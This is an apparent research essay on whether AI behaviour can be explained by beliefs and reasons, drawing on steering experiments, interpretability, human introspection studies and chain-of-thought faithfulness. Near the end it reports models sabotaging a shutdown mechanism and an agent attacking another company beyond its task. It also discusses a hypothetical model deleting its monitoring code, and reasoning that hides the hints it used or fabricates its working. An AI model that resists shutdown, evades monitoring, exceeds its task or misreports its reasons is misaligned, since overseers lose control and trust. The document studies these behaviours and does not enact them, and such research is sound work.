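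Changing the stakes separates belief from acceptance less neatly than the argument implies. Suppose the assistant assigns a 95% probability to the task being finished, and one more round of tests would mean a loss of 1 unit. If stopping too early would mean a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from stopping is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it should stop. If stopping too early would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 50, so it should keep testing. Its behaviour changes although its belief stays the same. An investigator would also have to check whether its probability estimate had changed, perhaps by offering it bets on whether the task was finished.

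The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that behaviour alone leaves too many explanations open, and that researchers can narrow them down by looking inside language models. Friedman and Duede themselves quote Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein's remark that "we have perfect internal access" to such models. Chlon and colleagues used this access to test whether Qwen2.5 relies on a running count when it predicts the next symbol. They used interchange interventions, which swapped a small part of the model's activity between paired sequences with different counts. This restored about 88% of the difference in the model's preferences between the two sequences, while swapping random parts of the same size restored none of it. Changing the prompt could not have shown this, because it would have altered the whole text as well as the count.

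Looking inside a model can also reveal what its statements don't show. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that, in the early rounds of strategic games, the beliefs that researchers inferred from models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Friedman and Duede concede that models' reports about themselves are often misleading, and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

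These replies count against studying behaviour *instead of* mechanisms, but Friedman and Duede want to combine the two. Their point about contexts also applies to the internal evidence. "Perfect access" means that researchers can read and change every number in a network, not that they know which numbers amount to a belief. An investigator could raise the stakes for the coding assistant and check whether the internal pattern supposed to mean "the task is finished" stays the same while the assistant's choice changes. Such a result would be evidence of belief rather than acceptance only if the pattern had kept its meaning in the new context, which the investigator would need further tests of behaviour to establish.

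## Experiments that change a language model from inside

If a coding assistant stopped because it concluded that its task was finished, then reversing that conclusion without changing the test report should keep the assistant working. Researchers can sometimes make such a change while a neural network is running, by altering the numbers that seem to represent the conclusion.

One of the clearest cases is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without a board or the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Neel Nanda and others trained 64 sets of probes on its internal activity, one for each square. The probes identified almost perfectly whether a square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. The researchers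 then edited the activity so that a square holding the mover's disc registered as empty. The list of moves was unchanged, but the network now chose moves that fitted the altered board. So an explanation like "it moved there because the square was empty" can refer to a state inside the network, and changing that state can change the network's moves in the way the explanation implies.

Many conclusions, unlike whether a square is empty, come in degrees and depend on both a prior and evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tried to change the two separately.

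### Evidence from the prompt, a prior from inside

The researchers asked language models whether they would say various statements. Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, all with answers that fitted one persona, and the researchers measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit it too. They used five personas that models rarely adopt unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions, and the fitting answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half.

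The examples in the prompt supplied evidence. To change the prior, the researchers used *activation steering*, adding a chosen vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. They recorded the activity in one layer after answers that fitted the persona and after answers that did not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this difference should push the model towards the persona, and subtracting it should push the model away.

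The prediction follows in four steps:

1. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum. The log-odds of the persona are the prior log-odds plus the evidence.
2. Every example fits the persona, so an ideal learner would gain the same amount of evidence from each. Language models gain less and less, so the evidence from N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α), the same discount that Wurgaft and colleagues had applied to training steps.
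3. Suppose a model represents the persona as a direction in its activity, and the log-odds rise in proportion to how far the activity extends in that direction. Steering with strength m then adds a·m to the log-odds, where a is a constant.
4. This addition is the same whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the prior.

Together, these give:

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

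Here b is the prior log-odds without steering, and γ sets how much the examples count.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prior odds of a persona who dislikes music are 1 to 99, so b is ln(1/99), or about −4.6. Suppose also that the evidence from N examples adds √N/2 to the log-odds. The persona becomes more likely than not when the evidence reaches 4.6, which takes about 84 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the evidence only has to reach 2.6, which takes about 27 examples.

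| Examples | Evidence | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 7% |
| 16 | 2 | 7% | 36% |
| 36 | 3 | 17% | 60% |
| 64 | 4 | 36% | 80% |
| 100 | 5 | 60% | 92% |

Steering always adds the same amount to the log-odds. Adding that amount with examples instead takes 16 examples when the prompt is empty, but 64 more when it already contains 36, because later examples add less evidence.

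The table also shows how an explanation that cites only the prompt can go wrong. Somebody who saw a steered model adopt the persona after 36 examples might say that the examples had convinced it. The examples did contribute, since without them the steered model would have had only a 7% probability of adopting the persona. But an unsteered model given the same examples would have had a 17% probability, and the prompt would not show whether the model had been steered.

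### How well the sum predicted behaviour

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for every combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. Each average came from 100 randomly chosen prompts. To test the formula, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predictions and results, averaged over the five personas, was 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

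These correlations are high partly because many of the probabilities were close to 1, where accurate prediction is easy. Predicting the number of examples at which a persona takes over is a harder test. The correlations for this were 0.97 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen. But this formula, like the one for memorising and generalising, mostly had to interpolate between fitted conditions.

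The formula also worked outside the five personas. The correlation was 0.87 for traits that models readily adopt, such as an interest in science, and 0.96 for a task in which the model had to learn from examples that the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had been swapped.

The approach has several limits:

- *Strength.* The formula held for Llama-3.1-8B only at strengths between −3 and 3, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. Much stronger steering drove the answers towards 50–50, even after many examples.
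- *Method.* The researchers built steering vectors in only one way, and always to shift a model between two alternatives. With some models, including phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Such models may represent the persona in another way or not at all, or the method may have failed to find it.
- *Averages.* The formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual results. As with the predictions about films, an average can follow Bayes' rule when the individual answers do not.

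The study provides stronger evidence that examples and steering add up in log-odds than that steering changes a *prior*, because treating the steering as extra evidence would give exactly the same predictions. The researchers also did not measure belief separately from behaviour, since they took the probability of a fitting answer to be the model's degree of belief in the persona. They did rule out the possibility that steering only made "yes" more likely, which would have raised the share of fitting answers on half of the questions and lowered it on the other half.

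The fit doesn't show that the model calculates with Bayes' rule either. Some researchers think that in-context learning works like gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network's weights. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) notes that this account and the Bayesian one involve different mechanisms, but that context shifts behaviour systematically in both.

A rational-level model predicted the effect of a change inside the network without anyone tracing the circuits that turn the examples into an answer. A summary of inputs and outputs usually doesn't allow such predictions. But the experimenters needed access to the network's internals to build the vector from recorded activity and to try steering in different layers until they found the best one, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. The formula could not identify that layer or explain why steering breaks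 down at high strengths.

### Steering a model's view of a story

An intervention on a belief should affect behaviour only through that belief. A follow-up, *Stories in Space* by Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), shows how hard this is to achieve. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and had it rate after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was so far, from 0 to 10. In one story, a boy called Samuel falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave, and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell, the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures, and both changes reversed by the end.

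Probes could predict these ratings from the model's activity in layer 9, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activity came from runs in which the model read only the story, so the information was present even without a question about emotions.

It was less clear whether the model used this information. When the researchers steered along a probe's direction in a single layer, the effect vanished within a few more layers and the ratings did not change. It lasted to the output only when they steered seven layers at once. Later layers may have recomputed the emotion from the text, which the steering had not changed. Failing to steer a belief in one place is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Vectors made by subtracting averages, as in the persona study, did work in a single layer.

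Successful steering also changed ratings the researchers had not targeted. Pushing the model towards sadness made it rate stories as angrier and less happy. The researchers had made a two-dimensional map of the emotions from the model's ratings, and distances on the map predicted the size of these side effects, with a correlation of 0.65. The map closely resembled one based on people's judgements of how pleasant and how arousing emotions are. For an arbitrary set of concepts, including animals and magic, a similar map did not predict the side effects.

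Steering for sadness may have raised the anger rating in at least two ways. Judging a story to be sad may make the model more inclined to find anger in it, in which case the rise in anger is a real effect of the belief that the researchers changed. Or the vector may have changed something broader, such as how unpleasant the story seemed, and that changed both ratings. The explanation "it expected a bad ending because it took the story to be sad" would then cite the wrong state. To decide between these readings, an experimenter could add a second vector that holds the anger rating steady and see whether steering for sadness still changes what the model expects.

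### What interpretability researchers ask for

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks call their field *mechanistic interpretability*. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require work in the field to deal with a network's internal parts and to use interventions to support causal claims. Both steering studies do this. But Barez and colleagues also warn that the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim to have identified the mechanism behind it.

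Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more. On their definition, an explanation belongs to the field only if it meets four requirements:

- *Model-level.* It explains the output of the neural network itself, not that of a larger system built around it.
- *Ontic.* It refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to useful idealisations.
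- *Causal-mechanistic.* It follows the process from cause to effect, step by step and without gaps.
- *Falsifiable.* Evidence could show it to be wrong.

They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with *telic* ones, which cite a purpose. They also call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful to a network if it gives the same outputs, and *explanatorily* faithful if its steps also match what happens inside. Bayes' rule is behaviourally faithful to the urn-guessing device that looks up its answers in a large table, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the one that calculates them.

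By this definition, the persona formula is not a mechanistic explanation, because it leaves a gap between the examples and the answer. "It stopped because it concluded that the task was finished" leaves a similar gap. Both explanations can still be true and useful, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not suggest otherwise. They also hold that how precise an explanation must be depends on its use. Their definition delimits a field of research and does not settle how many causes an adequate explanation must give.

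The model-level requirement excludes some causes of a coding assistant's behaviour. The assistant consists of a language model and ordinary software that runs the tests, returns the results and may end the session. If the software cut the session short, a complete account of the model's circuits would not explain why the assistant stopped. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the contrast between behaviour and mechanism because behavioural experiments contribute to mechanistic explanation. These experiments identify what needs explaining and can narrow down the possible mechanisms, especially if researchers look at unusual cases, patterns of failure and other signs of a particular algorithm. For instance, any proposed mechanism for the persona results has to explain why the effects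 of examples and steering add up in log-odds. That excludes a mechanism in which steering works only after the examples have made the model adopt the persona.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that every network has one correct division into parts. Researchers often break a network's activity down into simpler patterns with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and different settings produce more or fewer patterns. Many see this as a fault in the tool. Williams and colleagues reply that a neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism and also has a mechanism of its own, so neither level is the only mechanistic one, and the best level depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that a network contains a unique explanation that researchers can find. The circuits in the tiny XOR network each had many interpretations, which is a problem for their view. If Williams and colleagues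 are right, a belief could itself be part of a high-level mechanism, provided that some internal state plays the belief's role.

### Reading off beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that interpretability researchers look for *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case, and use them in explanations. The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of the most relevant attitudes in an AI system. The proposal has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out from behaviour alone what someone believes and wants. David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person, and researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network.

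Chalmers argues that finding the *concepts* active in a system is not enough, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal. Similarly, a probe might find a pattern in a coding assistant that means "the task is finished". The assistant should stop if the pattern is a belief and keep working if it is a goal. If the pattern is only a supposition, the assistant may be planning what to do afterwards. Steering could help to tell these apart, since strengthening a belief that the task is finished should make the assistant stop sooner, whereas strengthening the goal of finishing it should make the assistant persist.

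Many people doubt that AI systems believe anything because they doubt that these systems have minds. Chalmers responds with a broader notion than belief, which also covers simple devices. A thermostat may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees. These two states are enough for many explanations by reasons, because together they cause the heating to come on, and it would stay off if either were suitably different.

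The existing experiments fall far short of a full log. The Othello probes detected only one kind of fact about a closed game, and the persona study tracked only one pair of alternatives at a time. Neither recovered a system's goals along with its beliefs, and an explanation by reasons usually needs both.

### When one reason stands for several processes

A thought log would be most useful if each entry corresponded to one process, but language models often run several processes at once. Beckmann and Queloz call these *parallel mechanisms* and regard them as the norm. Even the Othello network seems to work out the board from many local rules, some of which apply only to a particular square. Claude, Anthropic's language model, adds numbers by several routes at once.

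An explanation can still be adequate when parallel processes produce the behaviour. When Claude 3.5 completed a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, at least two pathways contributed to the answer "basketball". One responded to words such as "plays" and "sport" and favoured sports in general, including football. The other responded to Jordan's name and favoured basketball over the alternatives. The explanation "It answered 'basketball' because the question was about Jordan's sport" covers both pathways, since the wording explains why the answer was a sport and the name explains why that sport was basketball.

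In other cases, one reason fits two processes only in circumstances where both lead to the same behaviour. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of words, produced by moving at random between neighbouring words in a hidden layout. The layout was either a grid or a ring of 16 words, and the model had to name a neighbour of the last word in the list. It could work out the layout, or use induction heads to copy from earlier in the list. If the list has already shown "lamp" next to "river", both processes favour "river" after "lamp", and the explanation "it said 'river' because the list showed that the two were neighbours" is true of either. Copying doesn't help the model identify neighbours that have never appeared together in the list.

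To separate the two, the researchers gave the model a list from the ring and replaced its activity at the last word with activity from a run on the grid. In the late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for the grid and raised the probability of neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring list. However, late activity at the last word may contain little more than the answer the model was about to give, and the grid run could have reached that answer by copying. Steering is better evidence because it uses a single vector for the difference between grid and ring, taken from other lists. It produced about 45% of the full change in preference, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering had a much smaller effect on neighbours that had not appeared together. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies and represents the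 layout.

A reason can also have its own mechanism and still fail to explain the answer. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly processes the logical form of an argument. Other mechanisms, which respond to the argument's content, can outweigh its effect on the answer. As a result, a model is more likely to accept a valid argument that apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions.

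Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logical circuit adds 2 to a score if an argument is valid and subtracts 2 if it is not. Other mechanisms add 3 if the conclusion is plausible and subtract 3 if it is not, and the model accepts any argument with a score above zero. The model then rejects a valid argument for an implausible conclusion, which scores −1, and accepts an invalid argument for a plausible one, which scores +1. Changing an argument's validity always changes the score by 4 but never changes the verdict. An investigator who found the logical circuit working correctly might say that the model rejected an argument because it was invalid, even though the model would have rejected any argument for that conclusion. The investigator could discover this without looking inside the model, by giving it a valid argument for the same conclusion.

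## What people and language models say about their own reasons

Someone could also ask the model why it rejected the argument. It might answer that the argument was invalid, which would be true and a good reason to reject it, but not the cause of the rejection.

A stated reason can justify an action perfectly and have played no part in causing it, as Davidson's point about "because" implies. A speaker who doesn't know the cause can still work out what would have been a good reason and sincerely offer that. Stated reasons are tempting evidence for a rational-level explanation because the speaker was there, often knows things about the situation that nobody else does, and usually gives an answer that makes sense.

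### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of experiments in which people seem to have given reasons that didn't explain their behaviour. In one of them, 52 passersby looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The knit or the sheerness would be a sensible reason for preferring some stockings to others, but it can't explain a preference between identical pairs.

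In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". On average, a relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box. Some may have been right. If 10% would have given the expected word without the pair, the pair made the difference for only about half of those who gave it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that other factors may often have mattered more than the ones they changed, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly.

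To find out where such reports come from, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and rate the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each fact had affected their ratings. People who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The table gives the correlations.

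| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgements with the same everyday theories of cause and effect that they apply to others. On this view, reports are accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit them. Nisbett and Wilson also proposed a stricter test of self-awareness, requiring a person's report to be *more* accurate than an observer's guess.

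*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe the process of deciding. This is a fair objection to using the experiment as evidence against introspection in general. But someone who offers a reason as an explanation is making a claim about causes, so the experiment tested the right thing for judging such explanations.

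### Swapped photographs

The stocking and detergent experiments compared groups, so they could not show which individuals were mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had *not* chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

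People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they reported afterwards. The reasons they gave for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had chosen. Some people cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. That feature cannot have caused the choice. Others mentioned a feature of the original face, so they had retained some information about their real choice.

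Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people notice the swap and don't say so. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, swapped eight of the choices, and gave people five seconds to look at each result before explaining it. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed what they had done, people picked out 84% of the swapped pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened, which usually indicates surprise or arousal, at swaps they did not report. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps, nine said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment.

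Recognising a swap later is weak evidence that someone noticed it at the time, because anyone who remembers the original choice can work out which result was wrong. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) found that people could recall their choices fairly accurately and still miss the swap. The pupil measurements are better evidence, but *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no sign that a tendency to meet social demands explains the effect. According to The Psychologist, Johansson also said interviews with the participants had ruled out fear of speaking up. Grassi and colleagues did not use a card trick, so more people may have noticed the swap in their experiment than in the original.

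If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know more about their choices than the original experiment suggested. But their stated reasons are no more trustworthy. Eight of the ten people who reported nothing said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen, although they knew they had not chosen it.

### When people report their reasons accurately

People do much better when they choose between options with clearly listed features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, which the researchers varied from choice to choice. Afterwards people said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated this from the choices and calculated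 the correlation between the two sets of ratings for each person. The correlation averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. When people chose between films, it averaged 0.57. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes.

These reports also passed Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test, which requires people to be more accurate about themselves than observers are. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for accurately judging what had mattered to that person, but their average correlation was 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People were less accurate about *how* they had combined the features, for instance whether they had simplified the task by considering only one. Between 35% and 47% described their method completely correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

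These results are compatible with those for the stockings. Morris and colleagues told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and asked only about features that were plausible reasons for choosing a home. Their questionnaire would not reveal whether a home's position on the right affected the choice. The timing of reports also matters. When psychologists compared ways of collecting reports, those people gave after finishing a task contained substantial forgetting or invention in every task studied.

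### How Claude added 36 and 59

Language models also give reasons after the event, and in one case researchers could compare the reason with the computation. In 2025 they had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "What is 36+59?" in one word, and it correctly answered 95. They then traced which patterns of internal activity had led to the answer. Two sets of patterns worked at the same time, an example of the parallel mechanisms common in these models:

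1. *One path estimated the size of the sum.* Patterns for a number near 36 and a number near 60 together activated a pattern for a sum near 92.
2. *The other path worked out the last digit exactly.* Patterns for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 together activated a pattern for a sum ending in 5.
3. *The two results combined.* The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: 6 and 9 make 15, so carry the 1, and then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. This method is correct, and anyone checking the explanation against the answer would accept it. But the researchers found no step in which Claude carried a 1.

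The two methods give the same answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, so the answers to most ordinary sums don't show which one was used. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the computation from inside, replacing the last-digit pattern for 6 and 9 with the one for 6 and 0 and leaving the estimate alone. The school method would then have nothing to carry and would give 86. The two paths should give 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to the estimate of 92.

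The researchers made a similar change while Claude was predicting a year in a list of references, which also required adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they replaced the pattern for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the last-digit pattern is a cause of the answer, but it is not evidence against carrying, because adding the last digits gives 15 in one case and 18 in the other, and both require carrying a 1. The evidence against carrying comes from the tracing, which can miss parts of a computation.

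The mismatch probably arose because Claude learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, while training separately shaped how it does them. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey told Scientific American that people may not really know how they do sums in their heads either.

Claude was wrong about its mechanism, but "It answered 95 because the question asked for the sum of 36 and 59" is still a good rational-level explanation, since a different question would have produced a different answer. An investigator who accepted Claude's own account would understand the reason for the answer but be mistaken about the steps that produced it. That error would matter to anyone who wanted to predict Claude's mistakes. For example, if the estimate were too far off, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten.

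### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Developers train many recent models, called *reasoning models*, to write out their reasoning before they answer, often at length. This text is called a *chain of thought*. It is more like thinking aloud than explaining a decision afterwards, so one might expect it to be more accurate.

Researchers have tested this with a design similar to one that Norman Maier used on people in 1931. According to Nisbett and Wilson, Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which did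 not help anyone. All of them said the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the moving cord had.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer key that the model had supposedly obtained without permission. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

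A chain of thought can leave something out and the rest of it can still be true. A hint may decide which of two answers a model gives, even when the model also has the reasons it states. But a reader who saw only the chain of thought would not know that the answer depended on the hint.

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for signs of this, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. A model might say "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Each justification might look sound by itself, but together they suggest that something other than the stated facts led to "yes". Reasoning models did this less than ordinary ones, but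 were not entirely faithful either.

The gap between stated and actual reasons therefore seems to have narrowed with reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another comparison in which three reasoning models were also much more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. That comparison is weak evidence about today's models because it used only hints about what the user believed, and its models date from around the start of 2025. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, still treats unmentioned factors as a reason to test written reasoning before trusting it.

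More recent work asks whether models have any access to their own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by planting a known concept in a model's internal activity and asking the model about it. In some conditions the model noticed the concept and named it correctly. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a small collection of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, plays a special role compared with the rest of its processing. Anthropic likened these patterns to the brain activity people can describe, and the rest to activity outside their awareness. If that is right, Claude may be able to report some of its states accurately while having no access to most of its processing, perhaps including its method of adding. Naming an active concept is also easier than knowing whether that concept caused an answer.

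### Editing the written reasoning

A chain of thought can itself be a cause of the answer. A language model reads its own earlier text before it chooses each new word, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as people do with long multiplication on paper. Researchers can test whether this happens by changing the text and letting the model continue:

- *Cutting it short.* If the answer stays the same, the missing part was not needed.
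- *Inserting a mistake.* If the answer changes to fit the mistake, the model was using that step.
- *Paraphrasing it.* If the answer changes although the meaning has not, the model was relying on something in the wording.
- *Resampling it.* The researcher removes a sentence, has the model write on from that point many times, and compares the answers with those from runs that kept the sentence.

As an invented example of resampling, suppose a model answers "yes" in 80 of 100 runs that keep a certain sentence. If it also answers "yes" in 78 of 100 runs without the sentence, the sentence made little difference. If it does so in only 30, the sentence had a large effect. The researcher also has to check whether the model made the same point in other words in the runs without the sentence, because this would hide the effect.

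*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that in early experiments, models often reached the correct answer even when steps in their written reasoning were missing or corrupted. In those cases, the written reasoning was at most a small part of the cause. But *Lie to Me* notes that the results depend on the model, the task and how the reasoning is structured. The text presumably matters most when a problem is too long for the network to solve without writing anything down.

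Written reasoning can pass these tests and still mislead. The researchers who studied Claude's addition also gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude could not calculate the cosine. Its internal activity showed that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and it then wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude changed its working to reach them. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude could calculate, the suggestion made no difference to its answer.

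The 0.8 in Claude's text was probably a cause of its final answer, since changing it to 0.6 should have led Claude to answer 3. But the text was misleading about where the 0.8 came from, and to detect this, an investigator has to change the suggestion as well as the text. Conversely, a model may settle on its answer internally and then write an accurate account of its reasons, in which case editing the account would not change the answer.

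### Predicting, justifying and explaining

Wang separates three claims that are easy to confuse in such cases. A system may *predict* a decision, give a plausible *rationale* for it, or *explain* it by identifying what actually produced or shaped it. Wang writes about language models that explain people's decisions, but the distinction also applies to models' explanations of their own behaviour. The table applies it to Claude's account of carrying the 1.

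| Claim | Evidence it needs | Claude's account of 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Correct predictions of new decisions | Good, since carrying gives the same answer whenever Claude adds correctly |
| Rationale | Readers find it clear and plausible | Good, since it is a standard way to add |
| Explanation | Evidence that the account identifies the actual source of the decision, and that rival accounts do not fit equally well | Poor, since tracing found no carrying |

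Good predictions and a good rationale are not enough for an explanation, because a system could predict a choice by one method and then make up the rationale. Wang therefore asks anyone who claims an explanation to state exactly what it is meant to identify, rule out this possibility, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the conclusion to the situations tested.

Suppose a language model correctly predicts that someone will turn down a coin toss that wins £110 or loses £100, and its explanation is that the person hates losses. The person might instead dislike any kind of risk. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could add £100 to every outcome, so the choice is between a certain £100 and a coin toss for £210 or nothing. Someone who only hates losses should now be more willing to take the toss, but someone who dislikes risk in general may still refuse.

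Changing the test report can likewise show whether a coding assistant stopped because the tests passed. We need a further comparison, like the one between choosers and observers, to find out whether the assistant's own statement adds anything. An investigator could show a different model the record of the session and ask it why the assistant stopped. If that model's explanations predict the effects of changing the report as well as the assistant's do, there is no reason to think the assistant has special knowledge of its reasons.

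## Investigations of what one system did on one occasion

An experiment on a thousand coding assistants could show how often a report that the tests passed makes an assistant stop, but not why a particular assistant stopped on a particular occasion. Likewise, about half of the students who gave the expected answer in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment would have given it without the word pairs, and the totals don't show which ones.

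Rescorla's defence of psychological explanation relies on experiments that establish how perception depends on light and priors in general. It leaves largely open the problem of finding out which factors were at work on one occasion.

People usually explain a single event after they know the outcome, when almost any outcome can be given a sensible story. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an OpenAI agent that attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. The agent noted that the attack might be outside its task but continued. An observer could say that success mattered more to it than staying within bounds. If it had stopped, the same observer could have said that it understood and respected the bounds.

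The correct explanation matters because the remedy depends on it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, and perhaps only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way round the filter.

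Unlike historians, investigators of language models can rerun a model from a saved record of the event with one thing changed, and can do so enough times to estimate the probability of each outcome.

### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they were told that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the mechanism, sometimes even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sabotaged it less often.

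Two explanations by reasons fit this behaviour. The models may have wanted to keep running for its own sake, or they may have wanted to finish the maths and taken that to be the more important instruction. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to distinguish between the two by building a similar test and running Gemini 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

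| Condition | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

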